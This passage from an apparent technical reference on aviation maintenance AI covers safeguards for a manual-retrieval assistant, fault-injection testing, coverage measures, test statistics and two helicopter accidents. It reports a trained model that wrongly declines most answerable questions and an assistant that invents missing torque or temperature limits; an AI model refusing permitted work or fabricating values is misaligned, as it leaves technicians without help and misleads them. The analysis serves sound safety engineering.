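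Maintenance questions are often only partly answerable, for example when the manual contains the procedure but the torque value is in a missing document. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. An assistant could do well on that test and still make up the missing number in an otherwise correct procedure.

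### Which safeguards would help

Quoting the approved manual word for word is the best protection against invented steps. *SEBRAG* (2025), which its developers tested on aerospace maintenance data, has the language model extract a passage from the source instead of writing its own version. In the Cessna case, there would have been no procedure to quote, so the gap would have been much easier to see. A citation alone would not have sufficed, since the invented answer already cited real figures. The software should quote the whole task, including its warnings and any continuation on the next page, with the document's revision number and date.

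But an exact quotation can still come from the wrong manual. Ordinary code can check for this before the technician sees a limit:

The assistant should show a limit only if the number and its unit appear in the quoted text, and the quoted page belongs to the current revision and applies to the aircraft and engine in question.

The 950 °C in the example passes the first two checks and fails the third. Removing pages for other variants before the search is better still, because the language model then never receives them. *RisConFix* (2025), a system that repairs unsafe drone settings, produced more effective repairs once the language model's instructions included the official limits. That is a reason to supply the limits, but the model's answer can still violate them, and a separate check can block such an answer.

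These checks can also miss an error when the configuration record is updated late. If the record still lists variant A, the 950 °C limit passes all three. The assistant could ask the technician to enter the variant from the engine's data plate and withhold the limit if that variant differs from the one on record. This takes a few seconds and does not rely on the language model.

If an assistant's answer has required fields, missing data leaves a visible blank that a paragraph would not show. For a question about an engine's condition, the fields could include the variant, the manual revision, the last flight with valid data and the number of flights received out of those flown. An entry such as "5 of 45 flights received" would show the gap that the average margin concealed. Ha and Islam also recommend a structured template, because their assistant did not consistently name the relevant section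 or task. Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the records, since a language model may invent a value to fill a blank.

Refusals are harder to get right. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that its developers had trained to abstain. It abstained on 89 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36 percent for the original model, but attempted only 44 percent of the answerable ones. If technicians asked 1,000 questions and the library had no answer to 50 of them, a model with these rates would correctly decline about 45 of the 50 and wrongly decline more than 530 of the others. More than nine in ten refusals would be unnecessary, and technicians would soon stop taking them seriously.

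An assistant is safer if it bases most refusals on specific failed checks, such as a missing manual or the wrong engine variant, rather than on the model's general tendency to answer or decline. It can still quote the parts of the task that pass those checks. For the rest, it should name what is missing and the document or person that can supply it. If a safety limit is missing, the technician should not treat the task as complete until someone has found it.

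## How robustness is tested

A robustness test has to show what the system advises when data is missing, wrong or unfamiliar, whereas an accuracy test measures how well it works with good data. Real cases are too rare to wait for, so engineers use fault injection, deliberately corrupting or removing inputs to see how the system responds. They usually do this with recorded or simulated data rather than by disabling sensors on passenger flights.

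| Step | What engineers do | Example for the illustrative engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. List hazards | Write down the advice that could leave a fault in place or create one | "No fault found" with 6 °C of EGT margin left |
| 2. Derive input faults | Work out which data errors could produce that advice | A temperature probe that reads 4 °C too low |
| 3. Inject them singly and together | Add the errors to good data | The probe reads 3 °C too low and the outside-air sensor 1 °C too high |
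| 4. Vary timing and length | Move the errors around and stretch them | Gaps of 5, 6, 40 and 41 flights |
| 5. Hold out aircraft and failure types | Test on engines and faults that the model never saw in training | No training examples of sudden turbine damage |
| 6. Run in parallel | Compare the advice with existing inspections, without acting on it | One year beside the scheduled task |
| 7. Monitor in service | Count misses, false alarms and withheld results | Faults that inspectors find after "no fault found" |

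Errors are much cheaper to find in the early steps. If engineers find an error in step 3, they lose some computing time, but the same error in service can destroy an engine.

### From a hazard to an input fault

Suppose the system gives an alert when the EGT margin falls below 10 °C, and the hazard is that it gives no alert when only 6 °C is left. Any error that adds more than 4 °C to the calculated margin can cause this. The error could come from an EGT probe that reads more than 4 °C too low, or from an outside-air sensor that reads 1.5 °C too high, because each degree there adds about 3 °C to the margin. If the engine loses 0.3 °C of margin per flight, repeating a value from 14 flights ago would also prevent the alert.

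Engineers can work backwards like this to determine how large the injected faults should be. If they injected only 20 °C errors, the system might pass easily without being tested against the hazard.

Engineers should add faults to the raw data, before any cleaning or gap filling, and follow their effects through to the message the technician reads. If they delete temperature readings only after the software has filled the gaps, they don't test the gap filling. They also need to test the installed version of the model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers train models with tools and languages that may not suit aircraft computers, and that moving a model to those computers can introduce subtle differences.

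### Faults together, and at awkward moments

A system that handles each of two faults alone can still fail when they occur together. If the true margin is 6 °C, a probe that reads 3 °C too low raises the calculated margin to 9 °C, and the alert still appears. An outside-air sensor that reads 1 °C too high also raises it to 9 °C. When both faults occur, the calculated margin is 12 °C and no alert appears.

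The number of tests grows quickly when faults are combined. Five inputs with eight types of fault need 40 single-fault tests, but testing every pair of faults on different inputs takes 640. Running each pair at five starting times and for four durations raises that to 12,800. Engineers can begin with faults that could share a cause, such as faults in sensors on the same connector or in probes exposed to the same ice.

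In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a simulated autopilot that had to reach a vertical speed of 2.5 metres per second. They required the aircraft to respond quickly, overshoot by no more than 10 percent, settle within 5 percent of the target in ten seconds, and stay there. They added noise to the vertical-speed sensor, the airspeed sensor or both, or made the readings fall steadily towards zero.

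With moderate noise, the autopilot responded in time and did not overshoot too far, but it failed to settle. With heavier noise, it also overshot too far. It still met the response-time requirement only because the noisy oscillations crossed the required level early. An engineer who checked only response time would have approved an autopilot that could not hold its target.

The researchers then measured each quantity with three sensors and used a vote among the readings. One faulty sensor per group no longer broke any requirement, even with faults in both groups at once. The researchers did not report results for two or three faulty sensors in a group, because they expected those faults to get past the vote. But the dangerous case is when two sensors give matching wrong readings, as the two frozen sensors did on Lufthansa 1829.

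The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. *Measuring the Angle of Attack* (Raab and Fezans, 2024) notes that a frozen sensor is harder to detect in steady cruise, so detecting a freeze within seconds during a climb shows little about detection in cruise. In maintenance, the most informative gaps to test are those on either side of a limit. The monitor described earlier switches to "not assessed" after five flights without EGT, so engineers should test gaps of five and six flights. They should also start the engine fault before, during and after the gap, and check what happens to the first unusual reading when data returns.

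### NADIR: sensors that fail together and agree

The European project NADIR (New Air Data Monitoring) deals with air-data sensors whose wrong readings agree with each other. EASA started it after several safety events in which a common cause affected two or more air-data quantities and the usual comparisons did not detect the error.

EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* describes a €760,000 project with Airbus as the contractor and Delft University of Technology as its partner. The plan was to build a simulation of a large airliner, collect fault scenarios, propose detection methods, test the most promising ones and recommend which to develop further. The fault scenarios draw on failure analyses, past incidents and operators' flight data. The methods considered included virtual sensors based on the physics of flight, methods that learn from data alone,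 and combinations of the two.

NADIR's fault scenarios test whether a method detects that sensors have failed. Its separate "robustness cases" test for false alarms. They contain no air-data fault, and a method passes if it raises no alarm, so a detector that never raised one would pass them all. This is a narrower meaning of robustness than the one used elsewhere in this reference, which also covers missed faults.

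Goupil (2026), in *Robustness Cases*, sets out four groups of these fault-free tests for Airbus:

| Group | How engineers run it | Sample values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight conditions | Replay recordings of real test flights | Angle of attack close to or in a stall; steady sideslip in cruise; air so unlike the standard atmosphere that barometric and GPS altitudes differ |
| Manoeuvres | Fly them in a simulator | Stick fully back, or fully forward, for 10 seconds; acceleration of about 1 knot per second up to maximum speed, then deceleration |
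| Strong wind | Add wind to the simulator | Wind reaching 90 knots in 190 seconds, 125 in 380 or 180 in 760; a 30-knot headwind or tailwind gust for 5 seconds |
| Long steady cruise | Run once for each design | A very long flight with no fault and almost no change |

The wind group also includes four wind records reconstructed from real flights. In one of those flights, up- and downdraughts during three to four seconds in cloud injured some of the cabin crew. Wind is a demanding test because a gust can look like a sensor fault. The long cruise can expose an estimate that slowly diverges or gets stuck at a limit, even though it looks like the easiest test.

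In another case, engineers falsify the recorded position of a spoiler, a panel on the wing, but leave the air-data sensors working normally. This tests whether a detector reports an air-data fault when the error is elsewhere, which could send a mechanic to the wrong part.

Goupil acknowledges that "it is impossible to be exhaustive" because there are so many combinations of configuration, flight condition and manoeuvre, and limited time to test them. The tests are therefore good for rejecting poor detectors, but passing them does not establish how often a detector would raise false alarms in service.

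EASA arranged an invitation-only workshop on 27 May 2026 to present NADIR's final results (EASA, 2026), but by early December no final report appeared to be public. The closest public evidence is a TU Delft master's thesis, *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures* (Porcescu, 2026). Its method runs three estimators, one each for the captain's, first officer's and standby sensors, and takes the median of their results. Each estimator compares models with and without a fault, as in the Delft research described earlier. Porcescu tested the method in an Airbus simulator on fault scenarios defined by Airbus, including simultaneous blockages, frozen signals and offsets. According to the abstract, it recovered the true airspeed and angle of attack even when all the physical sensors were faulty in different ways.

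This is a promising result for the hardest kind of sensor failure. But the abstract gives no false-alarm rate, and the full thesis is under embargo until March 2028. It is also easier to recognise that sensors are faulty when they are all wrong in different ways than when they are all wrong in the same way.

Real flight data can reveal problems that a simple simulation would miss. Raab and Fezans used recordings from the German aerospace centre DLR's research A320 to see how three kinds of angle-of-attack residual behave when all the sensors are working. In one manoeuvre, the nose pitched at almost 10 degrees per second. The vane near the nose and the accelerometers near the middle of the aircraft are about 10 metres apart, so the local angle of attack differed by about 1 degree between them. A simulation that puts all the sensors at one point would not produce this difference. Raab and Fezans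 also criticise published tests that include no wind, or only a constant one.

A maintenance monitor also needs both kinds of test. Its fault-free cases could include take-offs on the hottest permitted day, the first flights after an engine wash and several months of uneventful service.

### Measuring coverage of the ODD

Engineers can measure how much of an ordinary program's code their tests have run. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this measure is almost useless for a neural network, because every input uses all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100 percent. It is more useful to measure how much of the operational design domain the tests have covered.

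Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide the range of each parameter into bins and count the combinations:

> coverage = combinations with at least one test ÷ combinations that need a test

They tried this on a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five parameters: the height difference (100 bins), each aircraft's vertical speed (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values). That gives

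> 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

Adding one more parameter with ten bins would raise the number of cases to more than 550 million. To make the number manageable, the researchers assumed that the other aircraft flies level and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 cases. They then removed those where the aircraft are moving apart vertically or cannot meet in the time left. For example, an aircraft that can climb at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 533 feet in 10 seconds, so if a near miss means a height difference of 100 feet or less, only differences of up to 633 feet matter when 10 seconds are left. These limits reduced the total to 76,416.

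The team's existing simulations contained 1.97 million rows of data but covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.62 percent. The low figure is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed to cover them all. The method is useful mainly because it lists the missing combinations, which engineers can then simulate.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions used to shrink the list. If the other aircraft could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at 10 seconds would be 1,167 feet instead of 633, and many of the removed cases would matter again. The method also lets engineers remove very unlikely combinations if the regulator agrees. That saves work, but it could remove the edge cases that a robustness test most needs, because edge cases are unlikely by definition.

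Full coverage would not show that the system works, because a combination counts as covered after one test, even if the system gave the wrong advice in that test. Stefani and colleagues therefore describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient.

For an engine model, six ODD parameters with five bands each give 15,625 combinations. Adding eight types of input fault and four gap lengths brings the total to 500,000. Testers often compromise by covering every pair of bands instead of every full combination, which here takes as few as 25 tests before any faults are added. Those tests would include a hot day at a high airport and a hot day with a recently repaired engine, but perhaps never all three conditions together.

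### What EASA's MLEAP project found

In the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), the French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to show that training data is complete and that a model is robust. They worked on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. According to EASA (2024), the project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding.

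In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues drew on more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools they tested could isolate even some of these factors. The tools were still useful, but experts had to interpret the results. Galibert and colleagues recommend starting from the operational design domain, which shows what data to collect, and then using the trained model's errors to find what is still missing. The DLR method gives a clearer measure of completeness, but only for the parameters that someone has chosen to list.

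Generalisation bounds are mathematical limits on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on its training data. In tests, these bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep networks.

For robustness, they compared three families of methods:

| Method | Where it helps | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical: field trials, benchmarks, expert review | Realistic operation and particular catastrophic scenarios | Gives less confidence, and the system must already be running |
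| Statistical: measuring performance on many samples | Bias, variance and exploring rare cases | Cannot sample every input, and needs carefully prepared data |
| Formal: mathematical proof | Stability for all inputs in a region | Scales poorly, so most proofs cover only small regions |

They recommend combining these methods, which makes sense because each method has different weaknesses. None of the three tasks involved forecasting engine wear, so the findings apply only indirectly to models that do this.

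The damage-detection task had a target of 95 percent, and Galibert and colleagues ask how the errors in the remaining 5 percent are distributed. Suppose a test set contains 950 dents and 50 lightning strikes. A detector that finds every dent and misses every lightning strike scores 95 percent, but an airline could not use it to look for lightning damage.

### Holding out whole aircraft and failure types

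Lawal and colleagues found that a model looks better than it is when flights from the same engine are used for both training and later checks. Data from test engines should therefore be kept out of every stage of development, including calculating the averages used to scale the readings.

Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, follows this rule with NASA's simulated engines but notes that earlier exploratory work had already used the official test engines, so the new results do not come from a fresh test. Each time developers adjust a model after seeing test results, they risk fitting it to those engines. An airline can avoid this by setting some engines aside for one final test.

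A weak comparison can also make a method look better than it is. On the hardest C-MAPSS dataset, scaling the sensor readings separately for each operating condition reduced the typical error from 30.38 to 29.08 flights. But when Adeel gave the unscaled model the operating condition and compared each reading only with earlier ones from the same condition, its error fell to 28.09 flights. The difference between 28.09 and 29.08 could be chance, but scaling no longer showed an advantage.

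Engineers can also hold out failure types in the same way. If an airline knows eight types of engine fault, its engineers can train eight models, each without a different type, and test each model on the type missing from its training data. The correct output is an alert with an unknown cause, or "not assessed". If three of the eight models report a healthy engine instead, the system is likely to miss some new types of fault as well. The test can be too easy when faults are similar, because a model trained on one kind of turbine damage may recognise another kind that it would otherwise miss.

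### Pass criteria for the advice

A system can predict remaining life accurately on average and still give dangerous advice, so each test needs a required output as well as a permitted error:

| Injected situation | Required advice | Result that fails the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No EGT for six flights | "Not assessed", with the fallback task and deadline | Any "healthy" result or current forecast |
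| EGT sensor drifts down while the engine wears, and fuel flow rises | Alert, cause unknown | "No fault found" |
| Sudden 30 °C loss of margin with every sensor working | Alert, with the reading kept | Software deletes the reading as a sensor error |
| Healthy engine on the hottest day within the ODD | "No fault found" | False alarm |
| Technician asks for a limit, but the right manual is missing | No limit, and the name of the missing manual | A limit for another engine variant |

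Some of these criteria can allow no exceptions. For example, checking whether EGT has been missing for six flights only requires counting, so ordinary software should get it right every time. Detecting a drifting sensor involves uncertainty, so engineers need to set a minimum detection rate and a deadline, such as 95 percent within 20 flights.

For errors in remaining life, researchers often use the C-MAPSS score, which penalises late predictions more than early ones. If *d* is the predicted minus the actual remaining life, each engine adds

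> exp(−*d*/13) − 1 if the prediction is early (*d* < 0)
>
> exp(*d*/10) − 1 if it is on time or late (*d* ≥ 0).

An early prediction says that the engine will need attention sooner than it does. A late one leaves it in service too long.

| Size of error | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 flights | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 30 flights | 9 | 19 |
| 60 flights | 100 | 402 |

The asymmetry is milder than it looks, because a late error always gets the same penalty as an early error 1.3 times as large. For example, a prediction 30 flights late is penalized the same as one 39 flights early. In the earlier inspection example, a missed fault cost 250 times as much as an unneeded inspection. The score is convenient for comparing models, but its constants do not come from any airline's costs or safety limits.

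The total score can also get worse for reasons that have little to do with safety. In one of Adeel's comparisons, scaling the readings reduced the typical error from 29.20 to 28.18 flights but raised the total score from 12,616 to 13,289. Early predictions caused the increase. The points they added rose from about 11,924 to 12,602, while the points from late predictions fell from 693 to 687.

Part of the penalty for early predictions was unavoidable because the model could not predict more than 125 remaining flights, and 57 of the 259 test engines had more than that left. An engine with 195 flights left adds at least 217 points to the penalty, however good the model is. For safety, reporting the late errors separately, along with the largest one, is better.

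Detection figures can also mislead, depending on which cases they cover. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) includes a test on simulated aircraft engines with 16,800 rows of data, 10,707 of which contained a drift or step fault in one sensor. When the method gave an alarm on a faulty row, it identified the right sensor 89.4 percent of the time, but this figure excludes the faulty rows it missed. A method with the same figure that detected only half of the faulty rows would identify the right sensor in about 45 percent of all faulty rows.

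Almost two-thirds of those rows contained a fault, far more than an airline would see. If a detector found 80 percent of faults and gave a false alarm on 2 percent of healthy rows, almost 99 percent of its alarms on this test set would be genuine, compared with only about 4 percent in a fleet where one row in 1,000 is faulty.

### What 300 tests without a miss can prove

Suppose engineers inject 300 independent faults and the system detects all of them. The true miss rate could still be close to 1 percent. If it were exactly 1 percent, the chance of seeing no misses would be

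> 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percent. Only a higher miss rate would make such a clean result less likely than that, so 1 percent is roughly the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. For larger numbers of tests, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests:

| Tests without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

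To show a miss rate below 1 percent, engineers need 299 tests if they allow no misses and about 473 if they allow one. If they fix the software after a miss, they need to test it on new faults to claim the original result, because they have now designed it to pass the old tests.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If engineers inject 30 faults into the data from each of ten engines, and the system treats all 30 faults on an engine alike, they have only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26 percent. Generating more faults in software would not lower this limit, because the data would still come from only ten engines.

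The limit also applies only to faults like those in the test. If the 300 faults represent 95 percent of those that occur in service, the system might miss all of the other 5 percent. The overall miss rate could then be almost 6 percent, and running more of the same tests would barely reduce it.

Tests need to count false alarms separately. A system that raises none in 3,000 independent healthy flights could still have a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which would average one a day for an airline with 1,000 flights a day.

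### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Injected faults are usually simpler than real ones. A typical test adds a constant offset or a linear drift to one sensor, while the air data unit on Qantas Flight 72 sent brief spikes in several quantities and marked them as valid. The simulated-engine test above never added faults to the four operating variables, so it cannot show the effect of an error in outside air temperature, which would distort the expected values of many sensors at once.

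Sensor faults are easier to imitate than engine faults. A faulty sensor changes only its own reading, so adding 6 °C to a recorded exhaust temperature imitates a sensor offset fairly well. The same change is a much less realistic imitation of wear, because a worn engine also burns more fuel and its other readings change too. The exception is a sensor whose readings are used to control the engine or aircraft. If the controller acts on a false reading, the machine behaves differently, and editing a recording cannot reproduce that. Engineers then need a simulator that includes the controller, which is one reason NADIR uses both recordings and a simulator.

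Simulated engine data also limits what engineers can test. C-MAPSS has only one snapshot per flight, so they cannot use it to test how a model handles a sensor that freezes during the climb and recovers before landing. They can use N-CMAPSS for this. Neither dataset includes maintenance, and *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026) also criticises N-CMAPSS for wear that is too fast. A third dataset, from a 2025 competition, includes simulated maintenance but has only a handful of engines and fixed rates of wear.

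An airline can check its injected faults against a small set of real ones from its maintenance records. If the system misses 1 percent of the injected faults but 3 of 20 real ones, the injected faults are probably too easy. A system with a true miss rate of 1 percent would miss three or more faults in 20 only about once in 1,000 such checks. Similar miss rates would be weaker evidence that the injected faults are hard enough, because the records contain only faults that somebody eventually found.

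### What formal verification adds

A test checks one input at a time, while formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a region. A simple version uses ranges instead of single numbers. If the EGT margin is between 17 and 19 °C and the engine loses between 0.025 and 0.035 °C per flight, the forecast must be between

> 17 ÷ 0.035 ≈ 486 flights and 19 ÷ 0.025 = 760 flights.

No combination of values within those ranges can give a forecast outside these limits, so sampling them is unnecessary. For a neural network, software calculates such ranges layer by layer. The ranges tend to widen as they pass through the layers, and in a large network they can become too wide to be useful. Galibert and colleagues found that most proofs cover only small regions around particular inputs, and this widening is one reason.

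Such a proof can show that a small change in a reading will not change the forecast much, but it cannot show that the forecast is right. For example, a model that predicts 600 flights for every engine could be proven stable because its forecast never changes.

Engineers can also use formal methods to choose the tests. Bozzano and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a simplified system model, to generate fault scenarios that meet a chosen coverage target. They then simulated those scenarios with the full flight model. The verdicts matched those from ordinary simulation in every configuration they compared, so the formal approach found no extra failures. It did guarantee coverage and reduce manual work, though the guarantee depends on which faults engineers put into the model.

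In a maintenance system, a proof may be most useful for the ordinary code around the neural network. For example, one rule is that the monitor must never report "no fault found" after six flights without EGT. Five inputs that are each valid or missing give 32 combinations. Multiplied by 42 gap lengths (0 to 41 flights), two self-test results, two ODD results and four previous states, they give 21,504 cases. A computer can check all of them almost instantly. That would prove that the code follows the rule, provided the software correctly recognises when a reading is missing.

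### Running in parallel and monitoring in service

In a parallel run, the system receives live data and records its advice, but the airline continues its scheduled inspections. Technicians should record their findings before they see the advice, because a technician who expects a healthy engine may look less carefully.

A year of parallel running gives good evidence about false alarms, missing data and how often the system needs its fallback, but much less about missed faults. If one inspection in 1,000 finds a fault, 5,000 inspections will find about five. Even if the system detected all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45 percent. Most of the evidence about misses therefore has to come from the injected faults, and the parallel run mainly shows whether the conditions in those tests were realistic.

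Once the airline starts to act on the advice, technicians no longer inspect every aircraft, so evidence becomes harder to collect. Manual inspections of a small share of the fleet become the main check on "no fault found". Engineers can also inject faults into a copy of the live data every week, which would reveal, for instance, whether a software update has started to fill gaps that used to trigger "not assessed". The copy has to stay separate from the real maintenance records so that nobody orders a repair for an invented fault.

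The airline should also track how often flights fall outside the ODD. If the share rises from 2 to 6 percent after it opens new routes, the original tests no longer represent its flying, even if nobody has found a missed fault yet. New sensors, redesigned parts and retrained models are also reasons to repeat the relevant tests. When inspectors do find a fault that the system missed, engineers can add the original recording to the test set, with its noise and gaps intact, and require every later version to detect it.

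## How maintenance staff respond to alerts and to silence

A fault can remain on an aircraft even if the system passes all its tests, because maintenance staff have to act on the alerts. Whether they do depends partly on how often earlier alerts were right.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an airline makes 10,000 flights, and an engine has a developing fault on 5 of them. The monitoring system detects 90 percent of faults and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy flights. Then

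Suppose 5 of 10,000 cases involve a real fault, and a system detects 90 percent of real faults but also raises an alert in 1 percent of the other 9,995 cases. On average, it would produce 4.5 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 4 percent of its alerts would be real.

Only about one alert in 23 is real. There are 2,000 healthy flights for every faulty one, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about 20 false alerts for each faulty flight.

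Silence is much more reliable than an alert, as long as the data is valid. About 9,900 flights produce no alert, and on average 0.5 of them have a fault, or about 1 in 20,000. Among flights that the system could not assess, the rate is 1 in 2,000.

Sensor faults make the alerts worse. Suppose sensors are faulty on 2 percent of flights, and half of those flights produce a false alert as a result. A common remedy for false alarms is to wait until two flights in a row exceed the limit, but it works badly here:

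| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working sensors, alert after one flight | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Some faulty sensors, alert after one flight | 4.5 | 198 | 2% |
| Working sensors, alert after two flights in a row | 4.05 | 1 | 80% |
| Some faulty sensors, alert after two flights in a row | 4.05 | 101 | 4% |

Waiting to see whether an alert repeats on later flights removes nearly all random false alarms, if they are independent from one flight to the next. False alarms caused by a faulty sensor remain, because the sensor is still faulty on the next flight. Checking the sensors first is therefore more useful than waiting.

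An alert with a 4 percent chance of being real still deserves an inspection, since the earlier cost example put the threshold at 0.4 percent. Some firms appear to wait for far more certainty. Suresh Narayanan, chief executive of the maintenance company Jets MRO, told NBAA, the US business aviation association, that monitoring typically leads to action when models predict a 70–80 percent probability of failure within a set time, though he also named other triggers, such as a trend approaching the manufacturer's limit. Requiring that probability may be sensible before replacing a part, but requiring it before inspecting an engine would rule out every alert in the first row of the table. For those alerts to reach 75 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.015 percent.

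### What staff learn from false alerts

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or more slowly, to alarms after many false ones. Reliabilityweb's *Why more sensors can lead to less trust on the plant floor* describes how it develops in factories: a technician checks the first few false alarms properly, stops believing them by the tenth, and has muted the alert by the thirtieth. This is a trade writer's description, not a measurement, but it is plausible. If 4.3 percent of alerts are real, the chance that ten in a row are all false is 0.957<sup>10</sup>, or 64 percent, and the chance for thirty in a row is 27 percent. Technicians would therefore often learn to ignore a system that performs exactly as its developers promised.

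In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, students worked on another task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were genuine. About 90 percent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. If maintenance staff did the same with alerts that are 4 percent real, they would inspect about one in 23 and leave most of the real faults in place. The students had nothing at stake and were not licensed engineers, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

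Companies have a commercial reason to promise fewer false alerts. Airbus' *Keeping the fleet flying* (2024) says that expertise from a new partner, the equipment maker Liebherr, will improve its predictions and reduce costly "No Fault Found" cases, in which a workshop finds nothing wrong with a removed part. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reports that maintenance firms are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Batey's *Predictive Maintenance Uptake High Despite Privacy, Security Challenges* (2026) reports that a panel told a conference in February that the overwhelming majority of business-aviation customers use their manufacturer's predictive tools. The panel consisted of manufacturers, and wide use does not show that the tools are accurate. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Imperfect Predictive Maintenance Models in Discrete Manufacturing*,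 by Gutschi, Furian and Voessner, warns that missed and false alarms can, in the worst case, leave a production system worse off than before.

Measured results are more useful, and some of the best come from a helicopter accident.

### G-WNSR: a warning that two engineers saw

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A, registered G-WNSR, was landing on a North Sea gas platform with 11 people on board. About four feet above the deck, it began to spin to the right. The pilots got it down, and it stopped near the edge of the deck after turning 187 degrees. No one was seriously injured. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018) traces the loss of control to a failed bearing on the shaft that adjusts the tail rotor blades. If the bearing had failed earlier in the flight, the helicopter would most likely have fallen into the sea.

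The helicopter's vibration monitoring system (HUMS) had recorded the problem the day before. One indicator compares vibration energy in the tail rotor gearbox with the helicopter's own normal level, which counts as 1. The limit was 1.75, and the last reading of the day was just over 17.

That evening a licensed engineer downloaded the data. The main software showed every component in green. The bearing indicator was in a separate tool that gave no automatic alert, so the engineer had to judge a chart by eye. The chart adjusted its scale to fit all the data since early October, so the limit line, normally near the top, dropped to about a tenth of the way up. The large readings came from the last hour of this 82-day record, so they took up about one two-thousandth of the chart's width, at its right-hand edge.

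The engineer noticed that the line was in an odd place. He had never seen an exceedance on this chart, but he suspected one and asked a colleague to look. They tried to zoom in but couldn't. In the main software, dragging the mouse to the right, either up or down, enlarged an area. In the separate tool, only dragging down and to the right worked, and any other direction zoomed out. The user guide gave the correct movement but did not mention this difference. After several attempts, the two engineers attributed the strange chart to a software glitch.

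The first engineer was still uneasy and made a mental note to tell his supervisor, but he spent the evening on other maintenance tasks, forgot, and released the helicopter. Earlier in the shift, the police had called him home about an attempted break-in at his garage, and the AAIB considers that the stress probably contributed. It found that the hangar was calm and well organised, and that the engineer was conscientious enough to double-check safety-critical work himself.

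The data also went automatically to the operator's specialists in Norway, who found the exceedances the next morning and called Aberdeen at 13:11, more than four hours after the accident. The helicopter had recorded nine more high readings on its first leg that day, but the pilots had no display to show them. When the helicopter swung 45 degrees to the right on its next take-off, the pilots attributed the swing to the wind and continued.

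Alarm fatigue explains little of this, because the engineer had never seen an alert from this tool before and did not recognise a real one. Other users had received false alerts, though, many of them caused by a production problem. The manufacturer therefore reviewed the tool in 2015 and raised the limit from 1.75 to 2.5 in its newer software. G-WNSR's operator still relied on the older software with the lower limit, but the reading of 17 was far above both limits.

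After the accident, operators checked the same bearing across the S-92 fleet. By April 2017, 253 helicopters had reported back, and operators had removed 19 shafts:

| Reason for removal | Shafts removed |
| --- | --- |
| HUMS reading above 1.75 | 10 |
| Bearing felt rough or uneven by hand | 4 |
| Visual signs | 5 |

The manufacturer tested all 19 and found unusual wear in only one. At least nine of the ten bearings removed because of HUMS alerts therefore had no unusual wear, which is close to what the base-rate calculation predicts. At least eight of the nine removed after checks by hand and eye were also healthy. Ten alerts are a small sample, and operators were probably quick to reject any doubtful bearing so soon after an accident. The removals were also reasonable, since missing a faulty bearing could have killed everyone on board.

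### LN-OJF: a fault with no usable warning

Eight months before the G-WNSR event, on 29 April 2016, the main rotor came off an Airbus Helicopters H225 (then called the EC 225 LP) as it approached Bergen from an oil platform. All 13 people on board died. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018) found that one of eight small gears in the main gearbox had broken from metal fatigue. The crack began at a tiny pit in the surface of the gear's bearing and grew mostly beneath it.

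This helicopter, LN-OJF, also had HUMS. Airbus Helicopters reviewed HUMS data from more than 150 flying hours and found no clear trend and no abnormal vibration. The gearbox had vibrated less than the fleet average. Readings from the last flight are missing because the system never completed that session.

The sensors were badly placed to detect this fault. The helicopter had 25 vibration sensors, but only one to monitor both stages of this gear set. Damaged bearings produce faint, high-frequency vibration that weakens with distance, so a sensor needs to be close to the bearing. These bearings moved around inside the gearbox with their gears, and meshing gear teeth usually produce stronger vibration than a damaged bearing does.

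The manufacturer relied mainly on another method. A damaged bearing normally sheds flakes of metal into the oil, where magnetic plugs catch them and trigger a warning. After a similar accident off Scotland in 2009, the manufacturer tested this system and measured a total detection efficiency of 12 percent. The investigators estimate that LN-OJF's gear shed about 28 square millimetres of material before the final break-up. If the plugs had caught 12 percent of it, they would have held

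> 28 × 0.12 ≈ 3.4 square millimetres,

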